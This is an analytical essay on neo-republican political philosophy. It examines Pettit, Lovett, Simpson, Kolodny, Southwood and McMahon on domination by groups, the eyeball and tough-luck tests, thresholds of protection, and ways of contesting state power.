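Lovett and Pettit break Simpson's argument into ten steps and dispute only one, the claim that any set of people who might form a team already has the abilities the team would have.

Their counterexample is a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people who live near her route could attack her successfully together, though one alone could not. Lovett and Pettit say that even if two of them, picked at random, each wanted to attack her and would welcome help, they still couldn't do it. Each must also know what the other wants, know that the other knows it, and so on, which they call common awareness. The two also need a shared plan, or at least an obvious way to make one, such as a time and place to meet. In a healthy society most people would be horrified by the idea, so even asking around is risky, and the two will probably never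 find out about each other.

Lovett and Pettit call such a pair a merely potential team. An actual team is a gang that has already agreed to act. They call a team capable if it has not agreed to act but its members would know how to act together if they came to want to. Capable teams dominate people even if they never act, but merely potential teams do not.

Lovett and Pettit apply this to the people and the state. In a healthy democracy, citizens know that anyone who protests against a government's abuse of the constitution can expect support. They have civic groups to organise the protest and perhaps remember earlier protests they can copy, so they are a capable team against the government. But someone who tried to rouse them against a randomly chosen neighbour would be condemned. Lovett and Pettit think that the habits that prepare people to resist the state make them harder to recruit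 for persecution. They concede that citizens may not be a capable team even against the government if it has frightened them or if they don't care about politics.

Lovett and Pettit say that Simpson has not fully described the case of the three kind masters. If the masters already know how they would act together, they dominate the slave. Otherwise they don't, though with only three of them a single conversation might change that. Lovett and Pettit accept that the slave has good reason to keep the masters happy in the meantime, but they trace his fear to the chance that the masters will acquire a power, not to a power they have now. They deny that he fails the eyeball test, because it concerns whether someone has enough protection against a power that exists.

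The distinction is consistent, but it implies that a slave may have to flatter three masters even though none of them dominates him, alone or together. Neo-republicans usually treat a slave's need to flatter his master as a sign of domination. To condemn this slave's situation, Lovett and Pettit have to appeal to the probability that the masters will combine. They are entitled to do so, but it brings them closer to Goodin and Jackson's view.

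Simpson answered them in *Freedom and Trust* (2019). According to Moen, Simpson argues that norms keep groups from taking control of the law and using it against people, but that norms can change, so people still depend on one another's wills.

How much force this has depends on the size of the group. The jogger's two neighbours cannot control the norm, because it consists of what hundreds of other people would think and do. If they both turned hostile tomorrow, the norm would still be there to stop them. But when the group is the whole neighbourhood, the norm consists only of its members' own attitudes, and if they all turned hostile, no one would be left to disapprove. Lovett and Pettit can still say that the neighbours would have to discover their shared hostility before they could act on it. That is a real obstacle for strangers, but a much smaller one for a majority that already meets,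 votes and reads the same newspapers.

### Kolodny's generalisation and Pettit's 2026 reply

In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny turns Simpson's objection into a general argument that domination is inescapable. He attributes two principles to neo-republicans. According to possibilism, someone dominates you if he could interfere with you, however firmly he is disposed not to. According to will universality, any kind of agent can dominate you, including a group. Kolodny argues that you would suffer interference if every other person and group turned against you. Under possibilism, it doesn't matter that this will never happen, and under will universality, it doesn't matter that it would take a group. No law could protect you, because the people who enforce the law would be among those who turned against you.

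Pettit replies in the September 2026 draft of *Domination and Subordination* that Kolodny conflates two kinds of possibility. If an agent is able to interfere with you now, that agent dominates you. If such an agent might come to exist, or an existing one might gain the resources to interfere, then somebody might dominate you one day, and you should worry about that in proportion to how likely it is. With an actual dominator, you should worry both that he might interfere and that you are in his power even if he won't.

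Pettit argues that Kolodny's thought experiment establishes only the second kind of possibility. Everyone else might turn against you, but it doesn't follow that they now form a single agent. The argument develops his 2008 reply to Goodin and Jackson, using Lovett and Pettit's conditions for when a group is already able to act.

Pettit's example is a café full of hostile racists. They dominate a visitor if each knows the others would back him in taunting her or telling her to leave, even if none of them ever does. He and Lovett had earlier described a similar case, set in a southern American state in the early twentieth century. A Black customer walks into a café that has no formal rule against serving him, but everyone inside knows what would happen if a white customer objected. This is a persuasive case of domination by a group with no leader or formal organization.

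In a second café, each customer is just as hostile but thinks he is the only one. On Pettit's account, they don't dominate the visitor at first, but they do within half a minute, after one man mutters an insult and another laughs. Kolodny argues that in cases like this the customers' ignorance is hardly an external constraint on them, which neo-republicans usually require, and that it probably won't last. Pettit thinks the first point is irrelevant. He accepts the second, but thinks it shows only that domination is likely to begin soon.

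Pettit's argument about ignorance is strong. A burglar who doesn't know a safe's combination can't open it, although nothing prevents him from turning the dial to the right numbers, and it would be odd to say that he has the power to open it. The customers in the second café similarly lack knowledge they would need to interfere, so Pettit can distinguish them from a kind master, who has everything he needs and is held back only by goodwill.

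He is less convincing in treating this as a sharp line. The burglar might have all but one digit of the combination, and the customers might each suspect that two or three others share their views. The closer the customers are to being able to act together, the more power they seem to have, and it would be natural to count this as part of how easily they can interfere. Customers in the second café would then dominate the visitor somewhat less than those in the first, and strangers near a jogging route would barely dominate the jogger. Pettit prefers to say that the strangers don't dominate her and to treat the remaining possibility of interference as risk. Much the same protection would be justified on either view, but only his allows someone to be entirely undominated.

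A third café raises a different difficulty. Its customers are a rugby club on tour, friendly to everyone, and each knows the others would join in anything he started. They have no wish to hurt the visitor, but they know how to act together if they ever wanted to, so they are a capable team. By Lovett and Pettit's conditions, they have dominating power over her unless the law protects her well enough. Many large families, military units and groups of old friends are like this. Pettit's distinction excludes the countless groups that exist only on paper, but it leaves many real ones. For those he has to rely on the law, which deters them but leaves them able to act.

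Pettit also has to show that the people as a whole don't dominate anyone. He distinguishes groups that make plans from groups that only take ready-made ones. A local council can work out what to do about almost any danger to the public. The lifeguards it hires act together only on ready plans for a few emergencies, such as a swimmer caught in a current. The people are like the lifeguards. They have procedures for electing representatives and challenging the government, but none for picking out an individual and interfering with her. Pettit borrows a point from Lovett that drivers who avoid collisions by following the rules of the road together don't thereby have a joint plan for attacking cyclists.

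Kolodny answers that if the people wanted to harm someone, they would need only to stop checking the state and let it do the harm. Pettit replies that having a plan for doing something together doesn't give people a plan for stopping together. He compares Kolodny's argument to that of the sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie, who thought that a despot's subjects could bring him down simply by withdrawing their support. They can't, because none of them can count on the others to withdraw it too.

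The comparison helps Pettit less than it seems to. A subject who stops obeying a despot on his own is likely to suffer for it, so he needs to know that others will join him. Citizens who stop protecting an unpopular minority run no such risk, and they need no plan, because each can simply stay at home. Pettit could reply that the minority would then be at the mercy of the state, not the people, and that nobody decided to put them there, which may be correct but will not reassure the minority.

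Some democracies also give their people a procedure that a majority can turn against a minority. Pettit includes the power to challenge the constitution among the people's ready-made plans, and a constitutional amendment can contain almost anything. In 2009 Swiss voters used a referendum to ban the building of new minarets. Pettit's defence supports the claim that the people can't single out one person at random, but it works less well for groups that a majority can name in a law.

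### What is left of zero

If Carter and Kramer are right, a scale of domination measures the probability and extent of interference. Nobody scores zero on it, and a slave whose master is reliably kind may score quite low.

If Simpson and Kolodny are right, nobody scores zero on a scale of power either, because everyone lives among people who could combine against them. Both take this as a reason to abandon freedom as non-domination. Neo-republicans might instead keep the ideal and accept that it comes in degrees. A law that makes it harder for gangs to operate would still reduce domination, since it weakens some powers and need not strengthen others. But neo-republicans could no longer define a free person as someone nobody dominates. They would have to say that others dominate a free person only to a degree compatible with being free, and then explain what that degree is.

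If Pettit is right, many groups do not count as dominators, and a person need not be dominated by strangers just because they might join forces against her. But she still lives among agents who already exist, such as her employer, the police and the rugby club, and Lovett and Pettit say that total protection against them is impossible. So Pettit also needs a line above zero, below which others' power over her does not make her unfree. He tries to draw it with the eyeball test.

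## How much protection is enough?

A person passes Pettit's eyeball test if she can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Pettit uses the test to decide both which choices a society must protect and how well it must protect them. Someone whose protection meets the threshold in both respects counts as free. The test covers only relations between citizens. Pettit has a tough-luck test for government and a straight-talk test for relations between peoples.

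### What the eyeball test requires

The test concerns the reasons a person has for fear, whether or not she feels afraid. On Pettit's account, a man too timid to enjoy his freedom still has it if nobody gives him good reason to be afraid. A worker who defies a boss with the power to ruin her is brave, but she fails the test. The reason for fear must also come from someone's power to interfere. If a young painter flatters a famous one, hoping to win her friendship or patronage, Pettit would not conclude that the famous painter dominates the young one.

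Local standards determine what counts as a good reason. In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit appeals to the most demanding of them, so a society may dismiss a fear as mere timidity only if its members with the most demanding standards would too. If most villagers tell a tenant that she is silly to worry about her landlord, but a few people with higher standards think her worry is well founded, she fails the test. This doesn't help where nobody has higher standards, as in a society where everyone, including wives, thinks wives should defer to their husbands. Pettit could reply that the husband's power gives the wife good reason for fear whatever anyone thinks, but then local standards matter less than he suggests.

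The test covers only the basic liberties, so someone can pass it even if nothing protects her extravagant purchases, an example from Southwood's *Republican Justice* (2015). But a society can't make the test easier by shortening its list of basic liberties. If it protects speech and worship but not changing jobs, a liberty everyone could have at once, employers could dominate workers in that choice, and the workers would have good reason to defer to them. Pettit concludes that such a list is too narrow. He also expects that a society will need a good deal of redistribution before everyone can pass.

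Protection has to be equal as well as adequate. Pettit quotes Cicero's remark about liberty that "if it isn't equal throughout, it isn't liberty at all". Equality alone is not enough because, as Southwood points out, a state could give everyone the same miserable level of protection.

### Why protection need not be complete

Kolodny thinks neo-republicans really want insulation from other people. Pettit denies this in his 2026 draft, arguing that people can relate as equals without absolute legal insulation. First, some interference carries only trivial penalties, and nobody needs protection against it to look others in the eye. Second, social norms may be enough to prevent more serious interference. For example, a rich man might be able to have a critic expelled from the village club but know that his neighbours would shun him for it. If everyone can see that this holds him back, the critic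 has no good reason to defer to him, even if no law forbids the expulsion.

Such norms differ from the goodwill of a kind master, because the neighbours would shun the rich man whether he was kind or not. Pettit concludes that a society always needs law to define the basic liberties but does not always need it to defend them. But later in the draft he says that laws are necessary to promote non-domination among citizens. He may mean that a society needs laws in general, but that norms can fill particular gaps.

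It's harder to tell whether a norm is strong enough than whether a law exists. The rich man may care only about the opinion of other rich men, who also dislike the critic. Norms protect her only if the people whose esteem he wants are on her side, or at least unwilling to see her bullied. The people who most need protection are often those everyone else looks down on, so norms are likely to protect them least.

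### Three aims for a neo-republican state

Neo-republicans have proposed other aims for the state besides meeting the eyeball test. In 1997 Pettit held that the state should maximise non-domination. Lovett argued in 2010 that a just society minimises the total domination its members can expect to suffer, counting everyone equally. Since 2012 Pettit has held that everyone should have adequate and equal protection in the basic liberties. Southwood calls this last aim a hybrid, because Pettit wants citizens to have equal status as free persons but only sufficient undominated choice.

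The three aims usually favour similar laws, but they can conflict. Suppose a government can afford only one of three bills. One would build a railway to the coast for 50,000 smallholders, who own their land and have no boss. Another would speed up the hearings at which 20,000 full-time employees can already contest a dismissal. The third would give the right to a hearing to 500 live-in servants, whose employers can now dismiss and evict them on a whim. Suppose also that we can measure domination from 0 to 1, and that people pass the eyeball test if they score 0.25 or less. These numbers are invented.

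| | Railway | Faster hearings | Servants' rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | 50,000 | 20,000 | 500 |
| Domination of each, before and after | 0 and 0 | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.2 |
| Fall in total domination | 0 | 2,000 | 350 |
| People who newly pass the eyeball test | 0 | 0 | 500 |

Faster hearings best serve Lovett's aim, because they reduce total domination most. Pettit's later aim is best served by the servants' bill, since only the servants are below the threshold. The bill would also give them the same protection as the full-time employees. The railway reduces nobody's domination, but it gives 50,000 people a journey they can make without anyone's permission. Someone who wants to maximise non-domination counts new undominated choices as a gain, and might prefer the railway if he gave them enough weight.

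Lovett could give extra weight to severe domination. If we square each score before adding, the hearings still score higher, 600 to 385. If we cube the scores, helping the servants scores higher, about 360 to 140. But with 100,000 full-time employees instead of 20,000, the hearings would again score higher, 700 to 360. However much extra weight severe domination gets, enough small improvements will outweigh the servants' claim. Many people would find it odd to tell a servant that her employer may evict her on a whim because hearings would help so many office workers a little.

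In 1997 Pettit did not expect such conflicts to be common. He thought a state trying to maximise non-domination would usually do best by protecting people equally, since extra protection does most for those who have least. That is probably true of most budgets. Under his later aim, the servants have a complaint even when equal protection would not maximise non-domination.

### Does the remaining domination still matter?

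Suppose the government passes the servants' bill, so that every worker scores 0.2. The following year it could afford the faster hearings. Everyone already passes the eyeball test, so do neo-republicans have any reason to support them?

The answer depends on how strong a claim, if any, a person has to more protection above the threshold. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that if everyone had enough money, it would not matter morally whether some had more. If neo-republicans said the same about protection, the domination left above the threshold would not count against an arrangement, and the state would have no reason, as far as freedom is concerned, to speed up the hearings. But if a government could reduce everyone's domination just by changing one line on a form, concern for freedom would seem to be a reason to do so.

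At the other extreme, domination that remains after people reach the threshold might matter as much as any other. Someone who only wants to minimise total domination would take this view. The threshold would then mark the point at which we start calling people free, but it would not affect what the state should do.

On an intermediate view, the domination that remains once someone has adequate protection still counts, but counts for less. This seems closest to Pettit's own view. He writes in the 2026 draft that neo-republicans take any degree of domination to reduce a person's freedom, although someone with adequate protection still counts as a free person. The faster hearings would then be worth having, but a government could reasonably spend the money on hospitals instead. Spending it on hospitals would not justify leaving the servants as they were. Pettit does not say how much less the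 remaining domination counts.

Southwood makes a related point about equality. He imagines that full-time and casual workers are all above the threshold, but labour law protects the full-time workers better. He thinks the full-time workers have a less dominated status. Pettit might reply that status is all or nothing, so everyone above the threshold has the same status. Southwood compares this to bringing everyone up to some level of wealth and calling them all affluent. Even if they are, some are still more affluent than others.

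Pettit can accept the comparison and say that he only wanted everyone to be affluent. Southwood suggests how he could do this. A theory of justice can be used to guide governments or to judge how just a society is. Pettit's seems to be mainly a guide, so he could tell governments to bring everyone up to the threshold and still accept that a society with unequal protection above it is to that extent less just. If he does this, however, he has to grant that domination above the threshold counts against an arrangement.

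### Is any threshold arbitrary?

In the example, a person is free at a score of 0.25 but not at 0.26. One could ask why the line isn't at 0.24 or 0.3. Philosophers have had the same argument about sufficientarianism, the view that justice requires everyone to have enough. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, counts Pettit's 2012 theory among those that rely on such a threshold.

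Critics of sufficientarianism object that any particular line is arbitrary, and that no line could be important enough to justify a sudden change in people's claims. Paula Casal says that a person's claim to help drops sharply as soon as she reaches the line, and Richard Arneson says that what others owe her changes greatly there. Timmer replies that many theories without thresholds have the same feature. John Rawls, for instance, gives basic liberties priority over equal opportunity, so a person whose liberties become secure also loses her priority. This shows that the feature is not unique to sufficientarianism, but it will not persuade anyone who dislikes sudden changes of priority wherever they occur.

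Timmer also points out that a vague distinction can still be real. Day differs from night even though no particular moment separates them, and the servant at 0.9 is in a very different position from the employee at 0.1 even if nobody can say exactly where one position turns into the other. But if the line is vague, it would make more sense for the weight of a person's claims to decline gradually across the doubtful cases than to drop suddenly.

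A threshold would also be easier to justify if something changed in kind near it. Timmer observes that some aims can be completely met. Once a person is free from deprivation, getting richer does not make her more free from it. Pettit's test might work like this, because someone with no good reason to fear her employer cannot have less reason than that. On this view, a servant who could lose her home has to watch what she says. Good legal protection removes that need for an employee, so further protection would not change how she has to behave.

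An employee who can contest her dismissal may still face six months without pay and an uncertain verdict, so she has some reason not to annoy her boss. Faster hearings weaken that reason but may never remove it. To say that she passes the test, Pettit has to treat her remaining caution as ordinary prudence and not as the kind of fear that matters. That is plausible, but it requires judging how much reason for fear is too much, which the test was supposed to help us do.

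Timmer also replies that a threshold need not follow a natural line. He distinguishes thresholds that we discover, such as the calories a body needs, from political ones, which people adopt because they cannot say what they owe one another without them. A political threshold can be somewhat arbitrary and still be justified, especially if citizens choose it by a fair procedure and can challenge it later. Where it is unclear whether someone has enough, the law can treat her as if she does not, and require anyone who disagrees to prove otherwise. This fits Pettit's theory fairly well, since he leaves each society to specify its basic liberties. However, the people who choose the procedure may be those who already hold power and could lose it.

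### Criticisms of the eyeball test

Even if there is a reasonable threshold, the eyeball test may be a poor way to find it. Bögner, Elgert and Iselt (2015, *Focusing on the Eyeball Test*) call it a problematic testing device in Pettit's theory of justice. Their chapter appears in the proceedings of a Münster colloquium on his work (Derpmann and Schweikard 2016, *Philip Pettit*), which also include Pettit's reply to his critics there. Southwood's objections, published at about the same time, concern whether the test supports Pettit's view or a rival.

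Southwood objects that having enough undominated choice might not be sufficient to pass the test. He imagines a society in which everyone is above Pettit's threshold, but wealthy white men in positions of economic power have much more protection than anyone else. He thinks such a society would at best come close to passing. Whether it passes depends on what the extra protection does. If the men are only better insured against burglary, nobody else has more reason to fear them. But if they have lawyers who can defeat any complaint against them, their protection also gives them power over other people, and those people fail the test.

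Having enough undominated choice might not be necessary either. Southwood also imagines a society in which everyone suffers about as much domination as everyone else, some at work and others at home. Perhaps they could all look one another in the eye as equals. But the test applies to each relationship, and a worker still has reason to fear her boss even if he is bullied at home. The example is stronger if two people have the same power over each other, like Schmidt's gunmen in the Wild West. Neither has reason to think of himself as the other's inferior, but both have good reason for fear. In 2024, Pettit counted only reasons that come from an imbalance in the power to interfere, so both gunmen pass. If Schmidt is right that they dominate each other, Southwood's objection succeeds under that wording. In the 2026 draft, Pettit mentions the other person's power of interference but not an imbalance,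 so both fail.

Southwood's remaining objections are that the test might track something other than domination. People can feel humiliated without being dominated, as when members of a despised minority with good legal protection absorb the majority's contempt. Because the test involves looking others in the eye, it might pick out this feeling instead. It might also support a different theory of justice, which Southwood compares to the work of the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Darwall thinks that people must respect one another's authority to make claims, and concludes that laws should be ones to which no citizen could reasonably object.

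Each of Pettit's wordings excludes both possibilities, because he counts only reasons that come from someone's power to interfere. That makes the test less useful as independent evidence for his theory. A critic who thinks humiliation or unreasonable laws are the real problem will ask why other reasons for being unable to look people in the eye should not count. Pettit would have to answer from his arguments about freedom, not from the test.

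Pettit thinks it might be possible in principle to quantify the protection a free person needs, but that an intuitive test works well enough in practice. It does for the servant and the office worker. It is much less helpful for the employee facing six months without pay, because sensible people could disagree about whether she has good reason to be afraid or is just timid.

### Kolodny's tempering factors

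Kolodny starts from slavery and caste, which he regards as the clearest cases of one person being another's inferior, instead of using a test like Pettit's to pick out objectionable power. He then asks what "tempering factors" make ordinary inequalities of power less bad. As Pettit summarises them, an inequality of power is tempered if it is brief, limited in where it applies or what it can impose, easy for the weaker person to escape, or regulated as between equals. It is also tempered if the two people share a deeper relationship as equals.

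In *Relations of Inferiority*, Icardi gives the example of a student who is in a sense her teacher's inferior but does not necessarily have a complaint about it. Kolodny's factors may explain why. The course will end, the teacher can mark the student's essays but not choose her friends, she can probably drop the class, and the school's rules bind them both. Outside the classroom they are fellow citizens. If we removed these features one at a time, the teacher would gradually come to resemble a master.

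The factors and the eyeball test often lead to the same result. A worker who could get an equally good job tomorrow can escape her boss, and for the same reason she has little cause to fear him. They give different results for the mugger. His power lasts only two minutes, so by Kolodny's standard it hardly makes his victim an inferior, but she has good reason to fear him. Kolodny can still condemn the mugging, because he recognises rights against invasion as well as claims against inferiority (*Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy*, 2022). For him, the wrong is the attack or the threat of it.

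The list of factors is more informative than the eyeball test, since it shows what to look for and therefore what to change, but it does not supply a threshold. Kolodny says that tempered inequalities are not bad, or are less bad, so he needs a way to decide which. One job may limit the boss's authority to office hours but be very hard to leave, while another is easy to leave but gives the boss a say over how staff behave at weekends. Comparing them means weighing one factor against another, much as Pettit has to weigh the severity of interference against its difficulty.

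Kolodny's account also covers fewer relationships than Pettit's. Kolodny (2025), *Authors Meet The Critics*, maintains that only natural individuals can stand in relations of inferiority to one another, so a company or state cannot make anyone its inferior, although the people who run it can. Pettit thinks a company or state can itself dominate someone.

Kolodny accepts that the factors seem to be missing from people's relations with the state. The state is permanent and has few limits on what it can do, and people can usually escape one state only by moving to another. He therefore adds further conditions for officials: they must use their power only for impersonal reasons, live under their own decisions, give citizens an equal opportunity to influence them, and answer to citizens for what they do. Pettit objects that it is unclear whether a constitution must force officials to meet these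 conditions or whether they could simply choose to. If they could choose, then by Pettit's standard citizens would still depend on the officials' goodwill.

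## How open to challenge must power be before it stops dominating?

A government can protect its citizens so well that they all pass the eyeball test with one another, and still dominate them all. Pettit's *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016) gives the example of a benevolent colonial government whose laws keep employers, husbands and neighbours in check. Nothing checks the government itself, so the colonists are like the slaves of a kind master who also stops them from bullying one another.

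### Why control, and not consent or good results?

The colonists already have good results and are still dominated, so good results can't be what frees people from domination. Consent can't be either, because someone can consent to being dominated. A worker who signs a contract that lets her boss dismiss her on a whim has agreed to his power, but she is at his mercy from her first day. Even if the colonists had voted to join the empire, their vote would not protect them if the governor turned against them.

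Hardly anyone has consented to live under a state, but Pettit does not count that alone as domination. He argues in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* that a state has no acceptable alternative to continuing to exist. But it can choose how to treat the people who live under it, and they need to control that choice.

Citizens can't control the state one by one. Andrea can make Bob return her key because he holds it for her alone, but millions of citizens disagree about what the state should do. In his 2026 draft, Pettit concludes that citizens have to constrain the state together, in a way that protects each of them. Majority rule is therefore not enough. If a country has a lasting religious or ethnic minority, a state that always did what the majority wanted would be as alien to that minority as a foreign state.

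### From contestation to popular control

In *Republicanism*, Pettit relied mainly on contestation, holding that a government's power was not arbitrary if the people it affected could always challenge its decisions effectively. Officials had to decide on grounds that others could dispute, people needed channels for their complaints, and a forum had to hear those complaints properly. Most people would never bring a challenge, but the government would know that they could.

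*Two-Dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (Pettit, 2004) describes democracy as having an electoral side and a contestatory side. Elections help prevent a government from ignoring policies that the public has good reason to want, while contestation helps people stop policies that the government can't justify to them. Pettit remarks that few of us would call a country democratic if its courts were not independent, however fair its elections were.

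By 2012 Pettit had made control the central idea. He argues in *On the People's Terms* that a state can coerce its citizens without dominating them if they share equally in controlling it. His chapter *Democratic control* says that to control government, citizens must influence it, and their influence must push it in an acceptable direction. A passenger who grabs the steering wheel influences where the car goes but does not control it.

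The change matters for people who can challenge laws but have no part in making them. If the colonists had an excellent ombudsman and a court that annulled any decree harmful to them, they could get rid of bad laws. But if they wanted a law that the government in the capital hadn't thought of, they could only ask for it.

Pettit sets three conditions that the people's influence must meet. It must be individualised (citizens share in it equally), unconditioned (it does not depend on the goodwill of the government or anyone else) and efficacious (it determines what the government may do).

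A colonial assembly could meet any two of these and fail the third. If only landowners could vote for it, it might be secure and powerful, but the other colonists would have no share in its influence. If everyone could vote and the governor always did what it decided, but he could dissolve it whenever he liked, the colonists would have influence only as long as he allowed it. If a charter protected the assembly but it could pass only resolutions that the governor was free to ignore, the colonists would share its influence equally and securely, but that influence would be slight.

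For Kolodny, two voters have equal influence over an election if their votes are equally likely to decide it, assuming that every pattern of other votes is equally likely. He grants that this assumption is unrealistic, and that an election could meet his standard even if a persistent minority always lost or the authorities had gerrymandered the districts. Pettit needs a stricter standard, since he thinks that a minority without real influence lives under someone else's will. A conference paper, *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy*, argues that Pettit's proposals don't go far enough, and that equal influence would rule out some electoral systems and require measures to help poorer people stand for the legislature.

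The same paper questions whether citizens' influence over legislators can be unconditioned, because elected legislators have more power than the people who elected them. The objection has force, because legislators can often change the rules that let people influence them. Pettit's last safeguard is the people's readiness to resist, but Simpson thought this same power would let them dominate any individual. The people of one country could be both too strong, as Simpson's objection implies, and too weak, as the conference paper's implies, if they find it easier to combine against an unpopular neighbour than against a government.

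### The tough-luck test

Even a government that its citizens control will often decide against some of them, as in Pettit's example of a decision to build a prison in your neighbourhood. His tough-luck test is whether the people who lose have good reason to think they were merely unlucky, rather than subject to a hostile or indifferent will.

In the 2026 draft, Pettit says a government can pass the test even if the residents don't believe they were merely unlucky, since they may be mistaken. They can also keep campaigning against the prison. Nor does a hostile minister make the government fail, provided a properly working system would have put the prison there without her hostility. For example, if an independent commission scores forty sites for cost, access and safety, and the residents' site ranks first, the government passes even if the minister is pleased with the result.

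The case is more awkward if three sites score equally and the minister picks the one whose residents voted against her. The system allowed her choice but might not have produced it without her spite, so by Pettit's wording the decision seems to fail the test. His 2006 reply to McMahon suggests a remedy. He says the state should first rule out policies that go against its citizens' common interests, and then choose among the rest by a procedure that itself fits those interests, such as a parliamentary vote, a referendum or referral to an independent commission. Drawing lots might also work, but leaving the choice to the minister's private feelings would not.

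Several decisions can fail the test together even if each would pass on its own. A country with four regions might put a prison, an incinerator and a landfill site in the same one. If it had drawn lots each time, the chance of that region getting all three would have been 1 in 64. The government may say that it followed published criteria and that land is cheapest there. If that is true, it would show that nobody was targeting the region. But a criterion that always sends such facilities to the poorest region may show indifference to the people who live there, and Pettit counts indifference as well as hostility. To pass the test, the government would have to let them challenge the criterion as well as each decision.

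The tough-luck test also works only for a state that already gives its citizens adequate protection in their basic liberties and acts on terms they could all accept. If a state drew lots to decide who would be slaves, the losers could call it bad luck. To rule this out, Pettit can say that the slaves would fail the eyeball test and that people who regard one another as equals would not agree to such a lottery.

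### Lovett's procedural view

For Lovett, effective and well-known rules are enough to stop a power from being arbitrary, even if the governed have no control over it. His view is procedural because it depends on whether rules constrain the power, not on who made them or whether they are good. Lovett defends a conception of arbitrariness that departs from the usual ones in *What counts as arbitrary power?*. A separate article, *What is arbitrary power?* (2017), compares his view with Pettit's earlier and later ones and raises objections to all three.

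Lovett's view has the advantage of being fairly easy to apply. To find out whether a prison warden has arbitrary power over the prisoners, we look at the rules and at what happens to wardens who break them. Pettit also has to ask who controls the rules, and whether the prisoners have a fair share in that control.

The two views disagree if the colony has a rule-bound government. Its officials must follow a published code and apply it to everyone alike, and independent judges dismiss any official who breaks it. The colonists have no vote and no say over the code.

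If ministers in the capital can rewrite the code whenever they like, no rule constrains them, so Lovett can agree with Pettit that they dominate the colonists. Pettit thinks that requiring laws to be, for example, general, stable, public and uniformly applied does a lot to stop a state from singling people out. But such requirements leave the state largely free to impose whatever laws it wants, since a law that ruins all the colonists can be general, stable and public.

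Lovett and Pettit would disagree about this case only if rules also constrained the ministers. We can suppose that a charter lists the purposes for which the ministers may make laws, caps taxes and requires a year's notice of any change. The ministers can't amend it, and a court outside their control enforces it. Lovett would then have little reason to call their power arbitrary, but Pettit would say that the ministers still dominate the colonists, who control neither them nor the charter.

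Pettit seems to be right about this colony. The ministers could make many different laws for the listed purposes, and the colonists would have to live with whichever ones the ministers preferred. Lovett can reply that a charter allowing this much choice gives the ministers some arbitrary power, which a tighter charter would remove. But the tighter the charter, the less the ministers govern. In the extreme case, the colonists would live under fixed rules that nobody could change. They would have a serious complaint, since they couldn't govern themselves, but it isn't obvious that anyone would be dominating them.

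There are also cases where Pettit would see less domination than Lovett. One example is a small housing co-operative that has no rules about what its manager may do, but whose members meet every week and can overrule or dismiss her by a vote that no faction always wins. Pettit would say she barely dominates them, because they control her. Lovett would have to say that she has arbitrary power between meetings, unless he counts the threat of dismissal as an effective constraint. Pettit and Lovett would probably rarely disagree like this about governments, because people who control a government tend to make rules for it, and rules that only the government can enforce don't usually last.

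### McMahon's objection and Pettit's reply

In "The Indeterminacy of Republican Policy" (2005), Christopher McMahon objected that the ideal of non-domination may give citizens no guidance if their common interests determine which interference is arbitrary and they disagree about what those interests are.

Suppose landlords want the right to enter their tenants' homes without notice. The tenants call this arbitrary interference, and the landlords say that surprise inspections keep buildings safe for everyone. Reasonable people disagree, so parliament settles the matter by a fair procedure and sides with the landlords. As Pettit reconstructs McMahon's argument, parliament's decision now determines which interference is arbitrary, so a landlord who walks in does not dominate the tenants, though he would have if parliament had sided with them. Either decision promotes non-domination, much as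 a fair coin toss makes either result fair. Parliament therefore can't use the ideal of non-domination to decide how to vote, and the losers can't use it to object to the result. McMahon concludes that republicans need some other value to guide policy in such cases.

Pettit replies that McMahon treats "arbitrary" as if it meant "lacking a proper licence". For Pettit, whether interference is arbitrary is a question of fact, which depends on whether anything forces the interferer to track the interests of the person affected, as she herself would state them. A suitable procedure may license a government policy because the policy is not arbitrary, but the licence does not make the policy non-arbitrary.

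Pettit also thinks McMahon applies the wrong test to private power. A government must track the interests its citizens share and are ready to avow, but a private person who interferes with someone must track that person's own interests. Parliament's vote does not force a landlord to consider what his tenant wants, so he still dominates her and a republican can still object.

Pettit doesn't promise that a good state will remove all domination of this kind. The state may make mistakes. It may have no effective remedy, as some people say of domestic abuse when official intervention makes it worse. Or it may lack the authority to act, because its citizens would not avow a common interest in its acting. His example is a society where a widely shared religious belief puts wives under their husbands' power. He accepts that the state is not authorised to intervene there, though republicans can still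 complain about what the husbands are able to do.

This is a good answer to the claim that parliament can't go wrong, but it doesn't show that parliament can use the ideal to decide what to do. Pettit accepts that several policies may suit the common interests of citizens equally well, and he leaves the choice between them to a procedure. In the religious example, the state could reduce the domination of wives only by acting without its citizens' authority, which by Pettit's account would make its interference arbitrary. He doesn't say in his reply how much private domination would justify such interference. His theory is therefore more definite about what is wrong with the landlord's or the husband's power than about which law a government should pass.

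The reply also means that people can have access to a fair procedure and still be dominated. The procedure has to compel the power-holder, and procedures differ a lot in how much they can compel.

### Four ways to challenge a decision

Suppose the minister wants to put the prison in a district out of spite. The residents might have a right to be heard, a right to be given reasons, a power to delay the prison, or a power to have her decision reversed.

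If they have only a right to be heard, the minister must hold a meeting and listen. She may learn something or even feel ashamed, but if she doesn't, she can still build the prison. Subjects have long been able to petition kings, and republicans did not think this made them free.

A right to reasons constrains her more, because she can hardly publish her real reason and has to find a respectable one. Newspapers and opponents can attack a bad reason, but if nobody can do more than criticize it, she can still go ahead. Lovett might be satisfied if the law allowed her only certain reasons and an inspector enforced the list, even if the inspector didn't answer to the residents. Pettit would want to know who controlled the inspector and the list.

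The value of a power to delay depends on what can happen during the delay. If the residents can hold up the work for two years and there is an election in eighteen months, they have a chance to replace the official before the work starts. If the election is four years away, she can wait, but the delay still makes it harder for her to interfere, which lowers the intensity of her power by Pettit's measure.

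A power to reverse means that a court or tribunal can cancel the decision. On Pettit's view, this is the first of the four that could stop the minister's power from dominating the residents, though a delay that gives voters time to remove her might have the same effect. The residents must also be able to bring the case themselves and to afford it, and they must have an equal share in controlling the standards that the court applies. Pettit thinks each resident needs to be able to start a review, which she might lose, but doesn't need a personal veto. Personal vetoes would make it nearly impossible to build a prison anywhere and would give every objector power over everyone who needed one.

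| The residents have | Pettit | Lovett |
|---|---|---|
| Right to be heard | She still dominates them | Her power is still arbitrary |
| Right to reasons | She still dominates them, though bad reasons may cost her support | Not arbitrary if rules limit her reasons and someone enforces them |
| Power to delay | Less intense domination, and perhaps none if voters can remove her in time | Less arbitrary if the delay follows known rules |
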